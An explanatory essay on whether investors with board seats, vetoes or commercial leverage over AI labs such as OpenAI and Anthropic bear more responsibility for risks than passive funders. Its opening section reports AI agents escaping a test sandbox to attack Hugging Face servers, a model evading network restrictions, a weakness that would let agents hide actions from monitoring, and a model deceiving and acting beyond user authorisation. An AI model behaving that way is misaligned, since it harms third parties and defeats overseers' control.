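# Board seats, control rights and the responsibility of investors in AI labs

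## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In the AI industry, a "lab" is a company that trains the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known examples. Training takes enormous computing power, and the labs raise much of the money for it from investors. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an August estimate that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to these two companies.

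Investors in AI labs differ in how much power they have over the lab. A passive funder has money at stake but no special rights, inside information or commercial leverage. Other investors have enough votes to influence decisions, a right to block some of them, or a board seat. Some are strategic backers, which also do business with the lab, for instance by supplying its computing. Do investors with power over a lab bear more responsibility for the risks it takes than those who only supply money? And if an investor could have stopped something dangerous but didn't, was letting it happen a wrong in itself?

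The answer to the first question may depend on what "responsibility" means, because the word covers several relations between a person and a harm, and power matters more to some of them than to others. Most people would say yes, because they think someone who could have stopped a harm has more to answer for than someone who could not. The answer also has practical effects, since an investor who expects a veto to increase their responsibility has a reason not to ask for one.

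### What counts as taking a risk

A lab takes a risk with other people's safety when it goes ahead with something that might harm them even though it could have waited, tested longer or spent more on precautions. By this definition, a lab can take a bad risk even if nobody is harmed. Decisions to stop work, restart it or hold back a product are also decisions about risk, and OpenAI made all three kinds in 2026.

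In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, inside a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Hundreds of agents got out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, over roughly two and a half days. The agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

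The escape followed earlier decisions at OpenAI. Axios reported that about a month before the first alert, a team inside the company had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. The staff on call judged that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since conceded, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

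The California Attorney General goes much further, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have said that their own models hacked real systems during testing. That helps OpenAI in a comparison with its rivals, but somebody still looked at a warning in June and let the test run.

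OpenAI's next decisions went in the opposite direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's post of 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its coming model GPT-6 Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules class as critical. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

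OpenAI stopped more of its activities in September, after a research model in training got round its network restrictions on the 20th and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes and the run ended about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most powerful models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

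OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Restarting may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI chose to accept some danger to continue the work.

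The third decision was closer to ordinary business. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that it did so because the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor and tended to act beyond what users had authorised. Astra was not the model from the incident of 20 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," where alignment is the degree to which a system does what people intend. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists with hard tasks and one that reliably stays within its permissions.

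Different people made these decisions. Staff on call dealt with the June alert, and it is hard to see how any investor, whatever its rights, could have taken part in that judgement. When a release is planned weeks ahead, a board has time to meet and a large investor has time to telephone. So power over a lab is always power over some of its decisions. It may also be power over the conditions in which staff make the rest, such as the budget for monitoring or the weight that managers give to speed. The California Attorney General attributes the July attack to such a condition, an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the people who could have changed that culture matter more than whoever was on call on 27 June.

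### Four meanings of responsibility

People are causally responsible for a harm if their actions helped to bring it about. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without those actions. Someone can be causally responsible without having done anything wrong. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software, so whoever wrote the faulty code helped to cause the attack, but they were not necessarily at fault. Investors' money is also a cause, but the test works badly when there are many investors. Without any one small fund, the lab would probably have bought the same computers with someone else's money, so each small fund seems to make no difference, even though the lab would not exist if none of the funds had invested.

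Blame for the past also requires that the person could have acted differently, and knew or was in a position to know what was likely to follow. People have long disagreed about whether the outcome should affect the amount of blame, a problem the philosopher Bernard Williams named "moral luck". If the agents had stayed where they were, OpenAI's staff would have made the same judgement in June, and hardly anyone would have heard of it. The problem is especially acute for investors. Two funds might back equally careless labs, only one of which has a disaster. If blame depends on the quality of the decision, the two funds deserve equal blame.

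Duties for the future concern what someone must do now, and a person can have them without being to blame for anything. An investor that bought into OpenAI in August had no part in the July attack, but it may still have a duty to ask what the company has changed, perhaps a stronger one than an investor that sold its stake in June.

Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay or to act differently. It requires a rule that fits the facts, and proof. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 on two claims, public nuisance and unfair competition. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its conduct and surrender any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also asks for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each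 proven violation. No court has yet ruled on any of this, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls the business, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business. The state has added 100 "Does", placeholders for parties it may name later. It has not named any outside investor. That is weak evidence about whether investors are to blame, because an attorney general chooses defendants according to what he can prove under particular legal rules.

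An investor can therefore rank high in one sense of responsibility and low in another. A fund that put in a billion dollars and never gave an opinion may have made a larger causal contribution than a small investor with a veto, but the small investor may still deserve more of the blame.

### Shares, boards and directors

A company is a legal person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners hold shares, which normally carry a claim on profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors but do not run the business themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who manages the company from day to day. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company's benefit. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors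 must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the business affects.

An ordinary shareholder is therefore several steps away from any decision to release a model. Investors who want to be closer to such decisions bargain for control rights, which are powers to decide, block or appoint. A veto is a control right to stop a decision that others want. Information rights entitle an investor to reports or test results that the public does not see. A board observer attends meetings and sees the papers but cannot vote. Paul Christiano, a director of OpenAI's foundation, is an observer on the board of the business. Leverage is the broader ability to change what the lab does, with or without a formal right. A company that supplies the lab's computing may have a good deal of it.

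Voting power in a company doesn't have to be proportional to financial stake. The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) describes two examples in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters, but a trust appoints four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's business but can appoint and remove every director.

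Even control of the board does not determine who decides on a release. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, although a safety committee of the foundation can halt a release. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board.

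### Why one investor might answer for more than another

Power is the obvious ground for responsibility. Someone who can prevent a serious harm without giving up much has a reason to act that a helpless bystander lacks. The relevant kind of power is capacity, meaning a real chance of preventing the harm without unacceptable losses. A contract's wording may be a poor guide to capacity, since an investor that could use its veto only by wrecking the company has less than its contract suggests. The objection to basing responsibility on power alone is that many people could prevent many harms, and we do not hold them responsible for every one.

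Investors also differ in what they know. An investor with access to OpenAI's internal security reports could have asked about the June alert, while one that relied on the company's announcements learned of the attack on 21 July, when it was over. Outsiders generally have little information. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies need not publish much. But basing responsibility on knowledge seems to reward investors who take care not to find out.

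Some duties come from a role, meaning a position someone has accepted. A lifeguard must go in after a drowning swimmer because that is the job. A strong swimmer who happens to be on the beach may also have a duty to go in, but only because they are able to. Similarly, a person who joins a lab's board accepts duties that an equally wealthy and wise shareholder does not have.

Another view bases responsibility on benefit, so that those who stand to profit from a risk should bear some of the burden when it goes wrong. California's demand that OpenAI give up profits from risky practices reflects this view. But the investors who benefit most are not always the most powerful. A passive funder with a tenth of the shares gains far more from a successful gamble than an investor with a hundredth of the shares and a veto. Anyone who thinks that power is what makes investors responsible has to show that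 it adds to their responsibility beyond what benefit already explains.

### Three investors and one release

Real investors usually have several of these things at once, which makes it hard to tell how each one affects their responsibility. An invented case lets us consider them separately. A lab is about to release a new model, and its managers have cut the safety tests short because a rival is about to launch. The tests so far have found nothing alarming, but nobody has run the rest.

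Backer S has a contractual right to veto the release. Backer T owns non-voting shares and supplies the computing the lab uses to train and run its models. Fund P holds 0.1% of the shares, with ordinary votes and no other rights.

S can stop the release with a letter. T cannot forbid anything, but it can threaten to withhold computing power, at the risk of breaking its contract and losing a large customer. P can write to the board and has one vote in a thousand, but shareholders do not normally vote on releases.

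The case doesn't specify what S and T each know, and that could change the ranking. Suppose the managers told S that testing was complete, while T's engineers noticed that the testing jobs had stopped early. Only S has the right to intervene, but it has no reason to think it should, because T has the evidence. T also stands to earn money from the release both on its shares and on the computing that the new model's users will consume.

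## What rights and leverage the backers of AI labs hold

Amazon and Google look much like Backer T. Each owns more than an eighth of Anthropic and sells it computing power, but neither has an ordinary vote. Real investors like Backer S, which could stop a release by sending a letter, are harder to find.

The most detailed official evidence about these arrangements comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can order companies to hand over documents. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. All three backers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The staff read contracts and internal papers that the companies supplied up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, they left company names out of many findings, so readers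 often learn that at least one backer held a right but not which one. Newer evidence about Anthropic comes from the prospectus it published before listing its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### Votes and the choice of directors

Shareholders elect directors and vote on major changes, such as a merger. Whoever can replace the board can also change who decides on releases, but at both labs most of that power lies with someone other than the outside investors.

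Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. A single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes, according to Financial Express. They hold it through a separate company and vote among themselves on how to use it. An investor that bought every Class A share would still lose an ordinary vote to the founders, who own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

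Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors through a Class T share, so the founders' majority does not let them choose most of the board. But the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them, according to a close reading of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no ordinary vote. Financial Express notes some legal exceptions. For example, company law commonly lets a class of shareholders vote separately on changes that would damage its rights. Amazon has 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, so together they would have almost two-thirds of such a vote. That vote would protect their investment but would not help them stop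 an unsafe model.

Amazon's financial exposure to Anthropic also goes beyond its 14.7% stake. It made much of its investment through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Exchanging all of them would have raised its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the cap as 12%, which must be measured differently from the 14.7%. Amazon keeps the remaining notes, which gain value as Anthropic does.

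Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but a Class N share turns into a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon must keep its shares for six months to a year after the listing.

OpenAI separates ownership from control more simply. After the restructuring of October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the business, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, but only the Foundation chooses the directors. SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI and cannot choose directors either. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have now invested in both labs.

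The table shows the position in late 2026. The Anthropic percentages come from the amended prospectus of 17 November, except for the founders' stake.

| Holder | Share of the company | Formal say | Business relationship with the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints and removes every director; its safety committee can halt a release | None as a supplier |
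| Microsoft | About 27% after October 2025 | Appoints no directors | Supplies computing, under an agreement revised in April 2026 |
| SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia | Minority stakes | Appoint no directors | Amazon supplies computing; Nvidia makes chips |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Seven founders | About 10% | 50.1% of votes on general matters | Two are chief executive and president |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | None |
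| Amazon | 14.7% | No ordinary vote | Supplies computing and sells Claude |
| Google | 13.7% | No ordinary vote | Supplies computing and sells Claude |
| Class A shareholders | Most of the rest | 49.9% of votes on general matters, all together | Usually none |

### Watching and being consulted

Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while competition regulators were examining the partnership. The seat let Microsoft hear about a risky plan before the board approved it, and argue against it in the meeting or by telephone afterwards. The FTC staff noted that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and have regular meetings on subjects that included safety and security. A backer may therefore lose little information by giving up a seat.

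The FTC staff also found that one person served as a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, an investor who left OpenAI's board in 2023. Unlike an observer, he had a vote on that board.

A backer can also have information rights without having anyone in the boardroom. In at least one of the three partnerships, the contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One cloud company looked at weekly revenue trends. An internal document described the partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what AI developers would need from data centres. A backer could have all this information and still not know that managers had cut a safety test short. Some backers got more technical material, including the specifications of advanced models and the methods for testing and deploying them. At least one partnership also let employees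 work inside the other company, and one of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

Consultation lets a backer give its opinion before a decision. At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a chance to advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice matters because an objection made after a release is too late. The staff cautioned that the backers had used these rights to differing degrees, and that the rights varied in how much they could affect a lab's daily work.

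### Vetoes and conditions on a launch

Investment contracts often let an investor veto decisions that could hurt its financial position, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that rank ahead of its own. Such a veto may give the investor a lot of power in a negotiation over money but no way to stop an unsafe release. The FTC staff's summary lists board seats and consultation rights as ways for a backer to influence a lab, but it does not mention a veto over releases. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has the clearest power to stop a release at OpenAI.

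In at least one partnership the staff described, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the backer's cloud. The backer wanted its customers to get new models as early as the lab's own customers did. Depending on the exact wording, though, the term might also give the backer something close to a veto, because it could hold up a model by refusing to launch it. The staff discussed the term only as a matter of competition, and a lab would surely argue that the backer had agreed only to sell its models and had no right to judge them.

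The same term could also make a release less cautious. A lab might want to try a model with a few of its own customers before giving it to a large cloud company's customers, but its contract might require it to offer the model to both at once.

### Money that arrives in stages

An investor can keep some influence by promising money now and paying part of it later. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion due immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Amazon added $5 billion during 2026 and committed up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae.

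The leverage an investor gets from staged payments depends on their conditions. If the contract requires Google to pay once Anthropic reaches a certain revenue, Google cannot later add a condition about safety testing. Such a milestone would also give the lab a reason to release sooner. An investor that wants staged payments to encourage caution has to write that into the contract at the start, or keep some freedom to decide whether the lab has met the conditions.

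An investor's leverage also depends on how badly the lab needs the money. Anthropic was much smaller when Amazon invested its first $4 billion in 2023. By 30 June 2026 it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures that thezvi quotes. It then raised more than $100 billion around its listing, including $26 billion from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies. Google bought $10 billion of those shares, which Infobae counts towards Google's earlier commitment. Anthropic would not want to lose the remaining $20 billion of that commitment, but it could probably keep working without it.

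Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that the shares in the $26 billion sale carry no votes, which is another way the later investors got less influence for their money.

### Licences to the technology

A licence to a lab's intellectual property lets a backer use the lab's models or methods in its own work. Multiple partnerships in the FTC study gave the cloud company access to its partner's core technology, and some also gave it the right to test that technology or sell products based on it. One cloud company could access its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

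Such a licence strengthens the backer in a dispute because the backer has less to lose if the partnership ends, so a lab's threat to leave carries little weight. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

But a licence is a poor tool for preventing harm, because it lets the backer use the lab's technology without giving the backer any power to stop the lab from using it. If the licence covers unreleased models, the backer may even be able to go ahead with something the lab has decided to hold back. The lab's restraint would then achieve nothing unless the backer held back too.

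Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026, after the FTC had finished collecting evidence. The staff report is therefore good evidence of what a backer could obtain from a lab when the lab was smaller and had fewer sources of computing, but it does not show which of those rights Microsoft still has.

### Computing power and customers

Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google far more than it did when the FTC studied them. FTC staff cited public reports that Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's. The prospectus lists those commitments as $110 billion and $111 billion, plus $31 billion for Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage".

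Anthropic's promise to spend money with Amazon makes it expensive to leave, because Anthropic would have to keep paying Amazon while also paying a replacement. Moving is also technically difficult, because engineers adapt their software to particular chips. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, warned that partnerships of this kind "can create lock-in". But a promise to spend money does not automatically give the supplier power over the customer, since a supplier that has signed a contract to deliver computing must deliver it.

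Without breaking any contract, a backer can put pressure on a lab that cannot easily leave. It can decline to provide extra computing capacity, offer worse terms at the next renewal or give a rival the newest chips first. FTC staff found that one cloud company expected that, if its partner ran out of money, it could recover its costs by renting the equipment to others or using it itself. While chips are scarce, a lab may therefore have more to lose than its supplier if the relationship ends.

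If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic, it would lose a huge customer and damage a company in which it owns a stake. At the price range Anthropic advertised before its listing, that stake was worth about 5% of Amazon's market value. These potential losses make a threat from Amazon less believable, but it could still ask for concessions.

A supplier can have leverage of this kind whether or not it owns shares. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that cites SpaceX's prospectus, reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did so, Anthropic would have three months to replace the capacity. Anthropic would lose no computing if ICONIQ Capital, an investment firm whose stake in the company press reports have valued at about $17 billion, sold every share.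 Ninety days is short notice for a contract of that size, but SpaceX could not stop a release due the following week by cancelling.

Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through Amazon and Google. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through the two companies' clouds, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google collect these customers' payments for Anthropic and keep roughly 16%. Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO prospectus that relying on so few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest and adversely affect our access to compute".

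Amazon and Google may have their most direct influence over a release as sellers of Anthropic's models. If Amazon's engineers thought a new Claude model was unsafe, Amazon could refuse to offer it on its cloud, provided its contract allowed this. The refusal would not be a veto, because Anthropic could still release the model through its own service and through Google. But Anthropic would have to explain to its business customers why one of its largest shareholders would not sell the model. If Google refused too, Anthropic would lose the channels through which it made almost half its sales in 2025.

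## How backers used their leverage over OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

The public knows much more about how backers have used their leverage over OpenAI than over Anthropic, because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Microsoft in 2024. His lawyers put executives' emails and text messages into evidence, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 of the documents, pointed out that Musk's side chose exhibits that helped its case. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is a useful check on those exhibits, because the authority, Britain's competition regulator, read internal papers from both companies and had no stake in the lawsuit.

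### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit the company hours later. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but the directors did not consult it. Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard.

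Microsoft wanted to keep its products running and to keep OpenAI's researchers away from its rivals. On the day of Altman's dismissal, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" and remained committed to Murati and her team. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to match the pay and shares OpenAI had promised its staff.

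On Sunday the board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, instead of bringing Altman back. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that Microsoft had a job for any of them who wanted one. That evening the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

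Microsoft did all this by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees, without using any right in its contracts. Employees who threaten to resign normally risk their income and any shares they have been promised, and the offer removed much of that risk. The directors had the same legal powers on Tuesday as on Friday, but if they had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees.

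Other backers also pressed for Altman's return. Stokel-Walker describes "huge pressure from investors" alongside the staff revolt, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support. But it called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver", finding that OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the petition and that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board. On that account, Microsoft's support may have been necessary for Altman's return but was not enough by itself.

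Microsoft acted without knowing why the board had dismissed Sam Altman. According to The American Bazaar, its first concern was whether there had been fraud, a security risk or an ethical violation, and Nadella testified that the board never gave him a clear explanation. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety. By that account, Microsoft did not help to overturn a safety decision. But it didn't have the review when it made its offer, and the directors it was helping to defeat ran a non-profit whose purpose was to make sure that AI benefited humanity. The directors were partly at fault because they asked everyone to accept a drastic decision based on one vague sentence.

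The regulator found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI had given it the right to appoint a member of the non-profit's board. Microsoft never used this right, and the January 2023 agreements did not include it. A Microsoft appointee might have heard the case against Altman before the vote, although the four directors who acted kept their plan from Altman, who was also on the board, until the last moment.

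During the crisis, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would want a bigger role in OpenAI's governance, as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*, relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on the enlarged board. Microsoft got only an observer seat, which it had pushed for and held for the next few months, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

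### Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors

On 21 November, while Altman was negotiating his return, he exchanged text messages with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should sit on the new board. The court first released the messages with most names blacked out. A fuller version came out when Nadella testified, and GeekWire published the names.

Scott gave a "strong strong no" to putting Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, on OpenAI's board. He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the idea when Nadella brought up Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both candidates because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Nadella's own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of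 the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

Microsoft had mixed success. Neither Greene nor Gordon became a director, but Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 names, according to The American Bazaar, and none of those people got a seat at first. Smith also warned that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "so mercurial" that appointing him would be too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". Nadella asked for Summers' phone number, and Summers joined the board.

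Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these conversations and that the board could have ignored him. When a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he answered, "None." GeekWire had earlier described the messages as "something closer to a shadow veto". The Competition and Markets Authority's view was closer to Nadella's. It found that Microsoft was consulted only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was not decisive.

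Nadella was right about Microsoft's formal position, since it could not have gone to court if the board had appointed Greene. But he leaves out the pressure on the people choosing the new directors. The outgoing directors wanted to end the crisis, and Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was still open, so they had good reason to avoid anyone Microsoft strongly opposed. Altman was also helping to pick the people who would supervise him, and the outsider he consulted was OpenAI's largest investor.

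Microsoft's objections were not necessarily bad for OpenAI. Google also competes with OpenAI, so a director with close ties to Google could have had a conflict of interest. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Few outsiders have had so much say over who would oversee an AI lab, and Microsoft used that influence to keep out people close to its competitors and to recommend experienced managers.

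### SoftBank's deadline

Backers' next big use of leverage concerned how OpenAI shared its profits. Since 2019 its business had been a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps. The non-profit would have kept a stake but lost its oversight of the business.

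SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, wanted the financial part of that plan to go through. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out an agreement to invest up to $40 billion, of which other investors would supply up to $10 billion. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. A second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall determines which investors get paid first and how much they can receive. If OpenAI missed the deadline, SoftBank would pay only $10 billion in December.

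Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion. SoftBank's board approved the second payment on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to Capacity, citing The Information. SoftBank's announcement lists no condition about safety.

SoftBank's condition was also narrower than OpenAI's original plan. SoftBank asked for a change in who would be paid, and its announcement does not require the non-profit to give up control. During 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in charge of the business, and SoftBank still completed the last $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December, bringing its stake to about 11% (*Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). The largest outside investment of the period was therefore compatible with stronger safety oversight than OpenAI had first proposed. SoftBank does not deserve much credit for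 this, because there is no sign that it asked for the oversight.

SoftBank's deadline probably also gave more leverage to Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose agreement OpenAI needed. A party that can hold up a deal can usually ask for more when delay is expensive.

### What Microsoft obtained for its consent

Microsoft's right to block the restructuring dated from its first investment. Under the 2019 agreement, certain "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and payments to investors, needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so OpenAI could not make any of these decisions without its approval. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but confirmed that its approval rights covered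 the conversion into a public benefit corporation.

Microsoft and OpenAI argued over how much of the new corporation Microsoft should own. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. A preliminary agreement in September 2025 gave Microsoft 32.5%, but new shares issued to other investors later reduced this to about 27%. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and the caps on Microsoft's returns ended. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new cloud services.

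One of the new terms removed a board power that bears directly on risk. Under the earlier agreements, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. An independent panel now has to make that declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

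Microsoft had an obvious business reason to want the AGI exclusion removed. It had built products on OpenAI's models, and a board that had already surprised it once could have cut off its access to the next generation. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the original plan, points out that the exclusion had protected the public by leaving OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that would be best for humanity. The non-profit can still stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, but it has less control over what Microsoft may do with the technology.

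In October 2024, OpenAI told the Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over the restructuring to gain more influence. The regulator classed Microsoft's right as a kind of financial investor protection, but added that the way Microsoft may have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence". OpenAI was not a neutral source, and earlier in the same investigation it had told the regulator that Microsoft could not materially influence it.

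### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, could also obstruct the restructuring, though they were not investors, because states supervise charities and can take them to court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. After she and Bonta intervened, OpenAI dropped its plan to end oversight by the non-profit.

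The two officials then negotiated conditions for letting the new plan go ahead. OpenAI's memorandum of 27 October 2025 with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the most important of them:

- When the directors of the business decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee stays with the non-profit, and its power to halt a release covers even models that meet OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
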